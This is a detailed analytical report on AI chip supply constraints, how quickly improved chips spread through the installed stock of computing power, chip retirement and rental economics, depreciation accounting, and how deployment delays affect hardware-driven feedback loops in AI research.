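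Memory was still scarce in late 2026. In August, Nvidia described "extreme pricing conditions" for memory and expected prices to rise further in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that over the next three months, Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, mainly because of long-term memory contracts. In November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said the company was also working with suppliers to get more wafers, substrates (the small boards on which packaged chips sit) and advanced packaging, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*.

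In August, Nvidia gave a rough idea of the size of the shortage. Its customers' forecasts implied that its sales would double in the following financial year, but it expected enough supply for only about 70% growth, which would cover 85% of what customers wanted. In November it raised its growth forecast to 75%. These figures come from the seller, and buyers who fear a shortage may ask for more than they need.

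Wei's and Huang's claims about power are compatible, although they appear to conflict. Power and buildings take longer to arrange than anything else a data centre needs, so a company that didn't start arranging them two or three years ago may now have nowhere to put its chips. Companies that did start in time are short of chips. Since Nvidia can sell everything it makes, chips probably limited the industry as a whole more than power and buildings did in 2026, with memory and wafers the scarcest inputs.

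Making more wafers will eventually require more fabs. A leading-edge fab takes about two to four years to build and equip, and then has to raise its yield. CNAS adds that chipmakers are slow to expand because fabs are so expensive and the business swings between boom and bust. They also remember overbuilding the last time customers exaggerated their needs. Nvidia may help its suppliers with advance payments, which would shift some of that risk to Nvidia. Still, if a company decides in late 2026 to build a fab, the fab will add nothing to output before about the end of 2028. Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales until at least January 2028.

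## How fast a better chip changes the total stock of computing power

Shortages of memory and wafers limit how many improved chips companies can make. How much those chips change total computing power depends on how many older chips data centres already have. If owners only replace the chips they retire each year, a chip twice as good as the last one takes years to make much difference. In 2025, though, companies bought more AI computing power than in all previous years combined, and at that pace a new generation can provide half of the total within about a year.

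The stock equation is enough to calculate how long this turnover lag lasts. The calculation below is original to this report.

### Counting the old chips

Suppose an improvement gives every new chip m times the computing power it would otherwise have had for the same money, and companies spend what they would have spent anyway. Time zero is when the first improved chips begin running, at the end of the pipeline delay.

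The stock's growth rate before the improvement is g, and the depreciation rate is d. Both are continuous rates, like interest that a bank adds every moment instead of once a year. For a stock that triples every year, g is the natural logarithm of 3, which is 1.10. If d is 0.2, chips leave the stock at a rate of 20% a year. Because that rate applies to a shrinking number of chips, 82% of the original chips remain after a year (e^−0.2 = 0.82), instead of 80%.

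If chips don't improve, a stock of 1 million H100-equivalents that triples every year reaches 3 million after one year. About 820,000 of the original million are left, so the other 2.18 million, or 73% of the total, arrived during the year. If new chips are twice as good, the 820,000 are unchanged and the 2.18 million become 4.36 million. The total is then 5.18 million, which is 1.73 times what it would have been without the improvement.

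The same steps work for any numbers. After t years the original chips have shrunk to e^(−dt) of their starting amount, while the total without the improvement has grown to e^(gt). Dividing one by the other gives the old chips' share of that total:

old share = e^(−(g + d)t)

The improvement multiplies everything else by m. Compared with a world without the improvement, the stock is therefore

relative stock = old share + m × (1 − old share) = m − (m − 1) × e^(−(g + d)t)

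At the start the old share is 1 and so is the relative stock, because nothing has changed yet. As the old share shrinks towards zero, the relative stock approaches m. Half of the gain has arrived when the old share has fallen to one half, which takes

time to half the gain = ln 2 ÷ (g + d)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. The size of the improvement doesn't appear in this formula. A chip that is 10% better and a chip that is ten times better both deliver half of their eventual gain in the same time.

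Growth and depreciation are added together because companies buy new chips both to expand and to replace broken ones. Both kinds of purchase raise the new chips' share of the total stock in the same way.

The formula simplifies retirement in two ways. It assumes that chips retire at the same rate whatever their age, although in reality few retire in their first year and many retire together when their generation is old. It also assumes that owners don't retire old chips sooner when better ones go on sale. Neither simplification matters much when the stock is growing fast, because g is then far larger than d.

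### Three growth rates

The table uses d = 0.2, a round figure whose true value depends on how long owners keep their chips.

| Growth of the stock | g | g + d | Half the gain | Nine-tenths of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.20 | 3.5 years | 11.5 years |
| 2.3 times a year | 0.83 | 1.03 | 8 months | 2.2 years |
| 3 times a year | 1.10 | 1.30 | 6 months | 1.8 years |

When the total stock of computing power isn't growing, companies buy new chips only to replace old ones, so an improvement spreads only as old chips are retired. Nvidia's installed computing power grew 2.3 times a year between 2019 and early 2025, and the world's stock tripled in 2025. Growth at those rates cuts the time an improvement takes to spread from 3.5 years to between six and eight months.

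The turnover lag is short at present because the industry is expanding so fast, and the rate at which chips wear out (d) has little effect on it. Raising d from 0.2 to 0.4 would shorten the time to reach half the gain only from 6.4 to 5.6 months for a stock that triples every year, but from 3.5 to 1.7 years for a stock that isn't growing.

Much of this growth comes from better chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the computing power of the leading machines grew about 2.5 times a year, with using more chips and using better ones each contributing a factor of 1.6. If the number of chips kept growing at that rate but the chips stopped improving, the stock would grow only 1.6 times a year. The next improvement would then take about a year to deliver half its gain.

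### What happens when growth slows

The expansion may not last. Each year, the cost of the leading machines grew by a factor of 1.9 and their power needs doubled. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output, but sees no guarantee that rapid growth will continue after that.

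If spending suddenly levelled off, the turnover lag would rise to 3.5 years only gradually. A stock that has been tripling each year takes in new chips at a yearly rate of 1.3 times its own size (g + d = 1.30). If spending then stayed at that level and chips stopped improving, the stock would still double in the first year and grow by about 40% in the second. It would stop growing only at 6.5 times its original size, when the fifth of it lost each year equalled the yearly purchases. Epoch AI also notes that flat spending can keep the stock growing for years.

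An improvement that arrives on the day spending stops growing delivers half its gain in about nine months. One that arrives after two years of flat spending takes about 22 months, and one that arrives after five years takes about 31 months. The lag lengthens gradually as the stock catches up with the rate of purchases.

### A tenfold improvement with flat factory output

A very large improvement in chips can raise total computing power quickly even if factories never make more chips than before. Suppose the number of chips in use stays constant because factories replace the fifth that go out of use each year. If new chips become ten times as powerful, each year's output has twice the computing power of the entire old stock.

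With m = 10, g = 0 and d = 0.2, the relative stock is

10 − 9 × e^(−0.2t)

The total stock of computing power doubles in about seven months. It reaches 2.6 times its original size after one year and 4 times after two years. It takes 3.5 years to reach half of the full gain, at 5.5 times the original size.

The time the stock takes to double depends strongly on m, the factor by which new chips improve. A threefold improvement doubles the stock in 3.5 years, a fivefold one in about 17 months, and a twentyfold one in about three months. If chips only become twice as good, the stock approaches double its size but never reaches it. After a large enough improvement, a company that needs twice as much computing power gets it within months, although the industry is still years away from having most of the benefit.

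Chip designers achieve far less than a tenfold improvement in one generation. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, somewhat faster than the longer-run trend. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes nearly six years.

For an ordinary generation, the value of m depends on whether spending or the supply of wafers is the limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 has about 2.5 times the peak rate of an H100 and costs about 1.5 times as much, so m is about 1.7 if spending is fixed. But a B200 consists of two dies, each about the size of the H100's single die, so each die has only about 1.3 times the H100's peak rate. If wafers are the limit and spending can rise, 1.3 is a better estimate of m. With m = 1.7 and no growth, the stock would be 35% larger after 3.5 years than without the new generation.

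### Steady improvement

In practice chips keep improving, and each improvement arrives before the last one has spread through the whole stock. As in Phelps's model, the stock's total computing power then stays a constant proportion below what it would be if every chip were up to date.

That proportion is easy to calculate. A stock in steady growth has to take in enough each year to cover both its growth and its losses, so

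stock = yearly new production ÷ (growth rate + d)

Let chip quality grow at a rate a and spending at a rate s. New production grows at a rate of s + a, and so does the stock, which makes the divisor s + a + d. Now imagine that owners could upgrade all their old chips to the latest quality overnight, as they can with a better kernel. Only spending would then affect how much each year's purchases counted in the stock, so the divisor would be s + d. Hence:

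actual stock ÷ fully upgraded stock = (s + d) ÷ (s + a + d)

The stock's computing power is a constant fraction of what it would be if all its chips were of the newest quality, so the two grow at the same rate. With flat spending, quality rising 49% a year (a = 0.40) and d = 0.2, that fraction is one third. The stock then has as much computing power as if all its chips were of the quality on sale two years and nine months earlier.

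Rising spending narrows the gap because it makes the stock younger. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. At that rate, s is 0.53 and the ratio rises to 0.65, equivalent to a lag of about 13 months. The stock would grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year (1.7 × 1.49), close to the growth Epoch AI has measured in the industry's new capacity since 2024.

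The same method can be used to estimate the effect of a lasting speed-up in chip progress. Suppose spending is flat and the time it takes chip quality to double falls from 21 months to about 10. The stock's growth rate gets halfway to its new level after about a year and nearly all the way after three. From then on, the stock stays 40% below the level effective compute would have reached if software had sped up by the same amount, a permanent delay of just under eight months.

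The time it takes to replace old chips delays the benefits of faster chip progress but doesn't lower the long-run growth rate of total computing power. This assumes that the pace of progress doesn't depend on how much computing power already exists.

### Testing the formula on three generations

The formula for the old share also describes how quickly one chip generation should displace another. If the stock grows at rate g, the chips installed in the last t years make up 1 − e^(−(g + d)t) of the computing power.

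Epoch AI has estimated each generation's share of the total computing power of Nvidia chips for every quarter up to the end of 2024. The total grew by a factor of 2.3 each year after 2019. Ampere, the generation before Hopper, had 4% of the total in the second quarter of 2020, and Hopper had 3% in the first quarter of 2023. The table counts time for each generation from the quarter given here.

| Generation | Time since 3–4% | Formula, d = 0.2 | Formula, no retirement | Epoch AI estimate |
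|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | 1 year | 64% | 57% | 49% |
| Hopper | 1 year | 64% | 57% | 49% |
| Hopper | 1.75 years | 84% | 77% | 77% |
| Ampere | 2.5 years | 92% | 88% | 87% |

The formula overestimates the new generation's share after one year because it assumes that all sales switch to the new chips on the first day. In practice, customers keep buying the old generation for a while. The estimated total for Volta, Ampere's predecessor, still grew by about 40% after the first Ampere chips appeared.

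The formula fits the later figures very well if it assumes that no chips retire. But the figures are weak evidence of the true depreciation rate, because the estimates remove few old chips. Ampere's total, for example, was almost the same at the end of 2024 as at the start of 2023. Arithmetic also guarantees part of the fit, since a generation that has stopped selling must lose share as the total grows. Still, the fit suggests that the formula's main assumptions, steady growth and a quick switch in sales, describe Nvidia's recent history reasonably well.

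Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a chip generation falls below half of the total about four years after its introduction. Ampere fits this rule, since it was on the market for almost three years before Hopper appeared, and Hopper overtook it about a year later.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide a newer test of the formula. Blackwell's share of all the computing power Nvidia had sold since 2022 was 11% at the end of 2024, 29% three months later, 42% by the middle of 2025 and 54% by the end of September, according to totals of Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates. It passed 50% around the start of September, eight months after the beginning of the first quarter in which Blackwell made up most of the computing power Nvidia sold. The running total had tripled in the previous year, and at that pace the formula gives a little over seven months if no chips are retired.

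Blackwell reached this share with far fewer chips. By the end of September 2025 Nvidia had sold about 2.3 million of them, compared with 4.3 million H100s and H200s. A chip's share of units can therefore differ from its share of computing power. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, published by an investment firm, says that "Hopper is the installed base". It counts 460,904 Hopper chips and 41,208 A100s in use in the clusters it tracks. But those clusters hold only about a tenth of the Hopper chips sold, and the figures count units, not computing power.

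The estimates of Blackwell's share could be too low. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares its model with figures from Jensen Huang, who said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. The model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. With Huang's figures, Blackwell's share at the end of October would be about 62% instead of 56%, so the switch may have been slightly faster than estimated.

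If Rubin follows Blackwell's course, it will make up half of Nvidia's computing power in the second half of 2027. Blackwell had the advantage of faster growth, so Rubin may take a little longer.

### The world's stock and its growth

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total computing power of AI chips sold by the main designers at over 15 million H100-equivalents. At full load, the chips alone would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. By then the B300 accounted for most of the computing power Nvidia was selling, and the H100's share of Nvidia's AI revenue had fallen below a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

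The January estimate included Nvidia's sales only up to late October. Adding later sales raised it to around 20 million for the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which means two-thirds of all the computing power sold by the end of the year was less than a year old. If the stock had also tripled in 2024, almost nine-tenths would have been less than two years old.

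Estimates of the growth rate depend on the period measured. In January 2026 Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October it reported growth of 2.5 times a year since 2024. The earlier trend includes 2023, when the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush to buy the new H100. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions grew about sixfold that year.

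These figures describe new production. When production grows steadily, the stock grows at the same rate. When production growth slows, the stock's growth slows later. In 2025, new production was 2.7 times that of 2024, while the stock tripled. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reported in November 2026, it will pass 50 million H100-equivalents around the end of the year.

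Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI considers them statistically insignificant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Epoch's data end in July, before Nvidia recorded any Rubin sales. Either way, the turnover lag changes little. Half of a gain arrives in about six months if the stock grows 3.3 times a year, and in seven and a half months if it grows 2.5 times. The confidence interval around the January estimate corresponds to a lag of five to seven months.

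A single company's stock of chips can shift to newer models faster than the world's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A stock that quadruples every year gets half the gain from a better chip in about five months. OpenAI rents most of its chips, so it can also get newer ones by outbidding other customers, but this doesn't increase the world's total computing power.

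No company's computing power can grow faster than the industry's forever. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. They would use about 80% of the total within five years. After that, their stock could hardly shift to newer chips faster than everyone else's.

### How far to trust the sales estimates

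Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers. For Nvidia, it starts with revenue from AI computing products, splits that between chip generations using the company's statements to investors, and divides each share by an estimated price per chip. Epoch AI says most of the resulting 90% intervals span about a factor of two. It is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips.

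Such errors matter less for the turnover lag than for the size of the stock. If every estimate were 30% too high, the stock would also be 30% too high, but its growth rate, which is all the formula uses, would be correct. Errors that change over time, such as assigning too much revenue to an old generation just as a new one arrives, affect the lag more. Epoch AI's two sets of estimates also differ in some details. The set that ends in 2024 includes no Blackwell chips, while the later set includes about 200,000 sold in the last quarter of 2024.

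Relying on peak specifications is another weakness. Epoch AI's index for AI agents gives older chips less weight than peak specifications do. The index grows 4.6-fold a year, and at that rate half the gain from a further improvement would arrive in under five months instead of about seven.

The running total of sales also includes retired chips. With d = 0.2 and a stock that triples every year, this would make the total 18% too high, which is modest compared with the other uncertainties. But the error is larger when the stock grows more slowly. If the stock grew by only 20% a year for a long time, cumulative sales would be more than twice the computing power still in use.

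Sold chips may also not be running yet. If installation takes one quarter, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in use. If it takes two quarters, the estimate falls to 12 million. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year said it took weeks. Some sellers record revenue before the chips reach the data centre, which lengthens the gap between recorded sale and use.

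Many chips are waiting to be installed because the stock is growing fast. When sales triple every year, the latest quarter's deliveries are a large part of everything ever sold. A constant installation delay also delays the whole turnover by the same few months, whatever the growth rate. Times measured from the sale of the first improved chips are therefore the formula's times plus this delay.

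## When old chips are retired and what replacement adds

The turnover formula assumed that chips leave the installed base at a rate of 20% a year. The true rate depends on how often chips break and when owners choose to switch off or replace working ones.

A chip that still works is worth keeping only if it earns more than its power and upkeep. Even then, the owner should replace it if, for the same amount of power and space,

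new chip's earnings − its power and upkeep − its yearly cost > old chip's earnings − its power and upkeep

The yearly cost of replacement is the new chip's price, with interest, spread over the years the owner expects to use it. This excludes what the owner paid for the old chip, because scrapping it won't bring that money back. If the owner can sell the old chip, the resale price counts in favour of replacing it.

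Electricity costs little compared with what chips rent for. An H100 with its share of the server and network draws about 1,450 watts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). With another 20% for cooling and a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about 17 cents an hour. In mid-October 2026 an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The older A100 uses about 11 cents of electricity an hour, and in early November it rented for an average of $1.49 an hour on Akash Network's marketplace. Staff, repairs and the building cost extra, but at that price even an A100 rented for only one hour in ten would cover its electricity.

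### How often chips break

In 2024 Meta published unusually detailed figures on failures during the training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times and faults in the chips' memory another 72 times. If that rate held all year and every fault destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would fail each year and a quarter within three years. The real loss is probably smaller, because technicians can fix some faults by restarting or repairing the chip.

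Heat makes failures more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) warns that extreme heat may wear AI chips out faster. Ostrouchov and colleagues found in 2020 that the reliability of the 18,688 Nvidia chips in Titan, an American supercomputer, depended heavily on how well the machine cooled them. *GATE* (2025), which presents a growth model, cites their study for a loss of about 30% a year, but uses that rate to cover both failure and obsolescence.

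A chip loses value as it becomes obsolete, but it doesn't slow down. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) values a chip at about 72% of its purchase price after one year, because newer chips offer more computing power for the money. The estimate leaves out hardware failures, whose effect seemed small in comparison. A year-old H100 still does as many operations per second as when it was new, so it counts in full towards the installed base until its owner switches it off.

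### What old chips still earn

The price of renting an H100 fell steeply for two years and then levelled off. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an average of $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and about $2.80 in July 2025, and the price was still about $2.80 in March 2026. H100s available without a contract had sold out that February, and the price of a one-year contract rose from roughly $1.45–2.00 an hour at the end of 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the shortage to soaring demand for Anthropic's Claude models and for open models, and to AI companies with newly raised money.

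Rents kept rising after that. By early October, H100s cost 35% more to rent than in January, and even A100s had become more expensive, according to figures from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Every chip the firm tracked rented for at least 9% more than it would have if its rent had declined in a straight line over six years. The firm invests in AI companies and so has an interest in good news, but Shanghai Metals Market's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000* also reports small rent increases for A100 and H100 servers around Shanghai in late September.

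In August 2026, CoreWeave announced a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* describes this as nine years after deployment, but that counts from the A100's launch in 2020. Nvidia sold A100s for several years, so the chips in the contract may be younger. Even so, the contract is strong evidence against an unnamed Google engineer's 2024 estimate, cited by Tom's Hardware, that such chips have a service life of one to three years.

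Mentions in research papers give a rough idea of when chips fall out of use. Air Street Press projects that about as many papers will mention the A100 in 2026 as in 2025. Mentions of its predecessor, the V100 from 2017, are down by a third, and the K80 from 2014 has almost disappeared. Academics may keep old chips longer than companies do, so these ages are probably near the upper end of how long chips stay in use.

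Old chips are earning good rents partly because new ones are scarce. Companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips turned to the H100, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean news report. Rents could drop a lot if supply catches up, but they would have to fall very far before electricity costs alone made an H100 unprofitable. For now, the installed base is probably losing well under 20% of its computing power a year, because failures are probably below 9% a year and there is little reason to scrap working chips. While the base is growing this fast, whether it loses 20% a year or much less hardly affects the turnover lag.

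### Adding chips and displacing them

If data centres have spare power and space, their owners can install new chips and leave the old ones running. The new chips then add their full computing power to the total.

OpenAI has grown mostly by adding new chips while keeping older ones. The data centres it uses drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to company figures that Epoch AI uses. During 2025 its computing power grew about 4.5-fold, as power use rose about 3.2-fold and computing power per watt about 1.4-fold. Most of its rental contracts are long, so older chips stay in use for years while newer ones arrive.

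When power is fixed, computing power can grow only if better chips displace old ones:

computing power = power × computing power per watt

Suppose a data centre has 100 megawatts for its servers and network, and uses all of it to run H100s. At 1,450 watts each, it can run about 69,000 of them. The operator then replaces them with chips that do three times as much computation per watt.

| | Power | Computing power |
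|---|---|---|
| Before the refit | 100 MW | 69,000 H100-equivalents |
| After the refit | 100 MW | 207,000 H100-equivalents |
| Old chips kept, new chips in a second 100 MW site | 200 MW | 276,000 H100-equivalents |

The new chips provide 207,000 H100-equivalents in both cases. But the refit adds only 138,000 to the total, because the operator has to remove 69,000. If new chips are r times as efficient per watt, the share of their computing power that adds to the total is

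1 − 1/r

If new chips provide three times as much computing power per watt as the old ones (r = 3), two-thirds of their computing power is a gain over what the site had before. A single generation usually brings a smaller improvement. According to Epoch AI, a Blackwell chip in one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks has 2.53 times the computing power of an H100 and draws 1.44 times as much electricity, so r is about 1.76. Refitting the same site with Blackwell chips would raise its capacity from 69,000 to about 121,000 H100-equivalents, and 43% of the new chips' computing power would be a gain.

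If the operator sells the old chips to someone with power to spare, they stay in the world's installed base, and the new chips add their full computing capacity to it. The old chips count as retired only if nobody runs them any more.

A refit also lowers output before it raises it. Suppose the operator replaces a tenth of the site each month, and that tenth is out of action for the month. If the new chips are three times as efficient as the old ones, the site runs at 90% of its old output in the first month and 110% in the second, and reaches three times its old output after ten months. If the operator instead replaces a fifth of the site each year, the refit takes five years, and output rises by 40% of the original level each year.

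Older halls may also not be able to house the new machines. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 130 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, while an eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts and is usually air-cooled. The operator may have to rebuild the cooling and wiring first, and until then the chips already there may be the best the hall can hold.

### When replacement pays

A new chip in an empty place earns its full rent. If it displaces a working chip, the owner gains only the difference.

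In early September 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour and a B200 for $6.75, according to data from the trading platform Ornn reported by 정. At those prices, a year of continuous rental brings in about $19,800 per kilowatt of power drawn for the H100 and $28,300 for the B200. An owner who swaps H100s for B200s takes in about $8,500 more per kilowatt each year. If each B200 costs $50,000 installed and the owner has to recover this over five years with a 10% return, the new chips cost about $6,300 per kilowatt a year, which leaves a gain of $2,200.

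The same chips would bring in $28,300 a year for each kilowatt of unused capacity they filled, or $22,000 after deducting the cost of the chips, before power and other running costs. An owner would therefore fill unused capacity before replacing old chips. Replacement should be rare when chips are scarcer than power, as they probably were for the industry as a whole in 2026. According to Air Street Press, the constraint is already shifting to power, land and cooling. If that continues, more owners will run out of unused capacity, and the smaller gain from replacing old chips will be the best available to them.

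Even with power fixed, switching to a much more energy-efficient chip doesn't always pay. B200 rents rose by 120% between January and early October, according to Asianet Newsable, compared with 35% for the H100. If a B200 still cost about twice as much to rent as an H100 in October, it cost only about 1.3 times as much in January. Since a B200 draws 1.44 times the power, swapping H100s for B200s in January would have lowered the owner's income per kilowatt even if the new chips had been free. However, spot rents swing widely, and an AI company may value a faster chip for reasons that rents don't capture, such as finishing a training run sooner.

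If the whole industry could get no more electricity, its computing power could grow only as fast as chips' performance per watt improved. At the current pace, that is about 29% a year, far below the growth of the past few years. Faster efficiency gains would then matter more, because companies could no longer make up for slow ones by buying more chips.

### Useful lives in company accounts

A company that buys a chip estimates how many years it will use it, called the chip's useful life, and spreads the cost over those years instead of recording it all in the first. Accountants call this depreciation. A $30,000 chip with a useful life of six years reduces reported profit by $5,000 a year. If the company estimates three years instead, the chip reduces profit by $10,000 a year.

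| Company | Earlier life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years | 5 years for some servers and network equipment, from January 2025 |
| Alphabet | 4 years | 6 years, from 2023 |
| Meta | 5 years | 5.5 years for most servers and network equipment, from 2025 |
| Microsoft | 4 years | 6 years, from mid-2022 |

Amazon extended its servers' life from five years to six, then shortened it for some servers a year later. In its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, it attributed the reduction to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. In 2026, Microsoft raised the life of its offices and data centres from 15 to 25 years, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. That change applies to buildings, so it doesn't show how long Microsoft expects to keep its chips.

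In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of raising their reported profits by depreciating their chips over too many years. He argued that five or six years is too long when Nvidia releases new chips roughly every year. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that it would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

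Nvidia's Colette Kress replied that A100s sold six years earlier were still fully in use. Mike Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, his company immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips last, but rental prices have risen since then, which supports their claims.

Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, defends the estimates on other grounds. A useful life is how long a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies can correctly give the same chip different lives. A company that plans to sell its chips after three years should subtract the expected resale price before spreading the cost, which brings its yearly charge closer to that of a company that keeps them for six. A company that overestimates a chip's life also has to record larger charges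 later. If the owner of the $30,000 chip finds after three years that it will last only one more, the owner must charge the remaining $15,000 in that year. When Amazon shortened its useful lives, it also recorded about $920 million in charges, mainly for equipment it had decided to retire early.

Cooper nevertheless thinks the critics may be right that early depreciation charges are too low. International rules require companies to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately if they have different lives, but American rules don't. A company using American rules can therefore spread the cost of parts that wear out quickly over the longer life of the whole asset.

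The investment firm Research Affiliates makes another argument for shorter lives. Its *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* accepts that chips keep working for years, but argues that they may stop earning good returns well before the end of their accounting life. Fortune (2026) cites the firm's figures for the H100, which show a profit of $36,000 in the second year and a loss of more than $4,400 in the fourth. The figures count part of the purchase price and the cost of capital, which the owner can't avoid by switching the chip off, so a chip that makes a loss on this measure can still be well worth running.

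The fourth-year loss also doesn't fit the rents of late 2026. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 in constant use brings in about $24,000 a year. It could lose $4,400 only if its yearly costs exceeded $28,000, about the price of a new H100. The companies' estimates have therefore held up better than Burry's so far. But most of these chips are less than two years old, and the shortage has supported their rents. Whether six years was right for a chip bought in 2026 won't be clear until the early 2030s.

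Neither side's answer gives the retirement rate that the turnover formula needs. An accounting life is a forecast made for financial reports, often for a whole class of equipment that includes ordinary servers and network switches. A chip can run for years after its owner has written off its cost, and a chip sold after three years may stay in use with its buyer. When Meta lengthened its accounting life from 5 years to 5.5, its depreciation charges fell, but the amount its chips computed did not change.

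### Why faster retirement is not a gain

The stock of chips adjusts to a change sooner when the chips have shorter lives. Rice (2026), in *The macroeconomics of AI capacity*, studies this in a growth model that includes both specialised AI hardware and conventional capital, such as buildings and ordinary machines. In the model, if a shock moves the stock of AI capacity away from its long-run level, half of the gap closes in about seven quarters, while conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust.

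The turnover formula also gives about seven quarters for half of a gain to reach the stock, if the stock isn't growing and loses 40% a year. But Rice's figure measures the stock's return to its long-run level, which also depends on how investment responds. Rice's model is also calibrated to advanced economies and assumes that hardware becomes obsolete quickly, while rents in 2026 suggest that owners are keeping their chips for longer.

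Rapid replacement also explains why spending on AI hardware can swing so much. If a stock of 100 loses 40 a year, purchases of 40 keep it constant. If purchases rise 10% to 44, the stock grows by only 4% in the first year, but net investment (purchases minus losses) rises from zero to 4. Rice likewise finds that, in the model, modest changes in spending cause large swings in measured investment while the stock moves little.

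If owners retired chips faster, better ones would replace them sooner, but the owners would have less computing power. Suppose two countries each buy 200,000 H100-equivalents a year and have electricity to spare. One loses 20% of its chips a year, so its stock settles at a million, while the other loses 40% and settles at 500,000. If new chips become twice as good for the same money, the country that retires chips faster gets half of its eventual gain in about half the time the other country takes to get half of its own.

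| Years after the improvement | 20% lost a year | 40% lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 1,330,000 | 775,000 |
| 5 | 1,630,000 | 930,000 |
| eventually | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The country that replaces its chips faster has newer chips throughout, but even after the improvement has fully spread, it has only as much computing power as the other had at the start. Retiring a working chip adds nothing when there is room for both it and its replacement. Rice likewise finds that longer-lasting hardware makes people better off. In the model, cutting depreciation by two percentage points a quarter benefits them as much as a 0.36% rise in consumption.

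Something similar may have happened in whole economies. Basihos suggests in *Technology Overload?* that computing made capital obsolete faster from the mid-1990s on, and that this may help explain why productivity growth slowed after a boom of about ten years. In the model, faster replacement helps at first. This is only one of several possible explanations, and it covers all kinds of capital, not just chips.

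When a site's power supply is fixed, retiring an old chip can increase computing capacity because it frees power for a more efficient one. In the 100-megawatt example, each H100 the operator removes frees enough power for new chips that do the work of three H100s. This works only if the new chips are ready to install. If the operator removes the H100s six months before the replacements arrive, the site loses six months of their computing for no benefit.

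## What the delay does to a feedback loop that runs through hardware

When AI helps to design chips, slow deployment reduces the available computing power and also slows work on the next generation of chips, because the missing chips would have run more AI to do that work. Every round of the chip-technology feedback loop includes the pipeline delay and at least part of the turnover lag. The loop can still accelerate despite these delays, because acceleration depends on how much improvement each round produces, not on how long the round takes.

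Suppose one doubling of chip quality gives AI enough extra computing power to find 1.2 further doublings. Those lead to 1.44 doublings in the next round, then 1.73 and 2.07, so chip quality doubles more than seven times in five rounds. If each doubling leads to only 0.8 more, each round produces fewer doublings than the last, and the total never exceeds five. The length of a round doesn't change these totals, but it does change how long they take to reach. Five rounds take 15 months if each lasts three months, and ten years if each lasts two years.

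### The condition for acceleration

In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study this question using a growth model with several research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. For example, better chips run more AI for software research, and better software gets more chip research out of the same computing power. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Diminishing returns work against both loops, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Growth is explosive if its rate keeps rising.

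Davidson and colleagues find that this happens if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. How quickly owners replace old chips doesn't change the strength of either loop. Phelps's result implies that embodied progress leads to the same long-run growth rate as disembodied progress, and that the depreciation rate affects only how far the installed base lags behind the newest chips.

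In a simple version with only software and chips, fixed spending and given returns to research, growth accelerates if

(AI's share of software research × return to software research) + (AI's share of chip research × return to chip research) > 1

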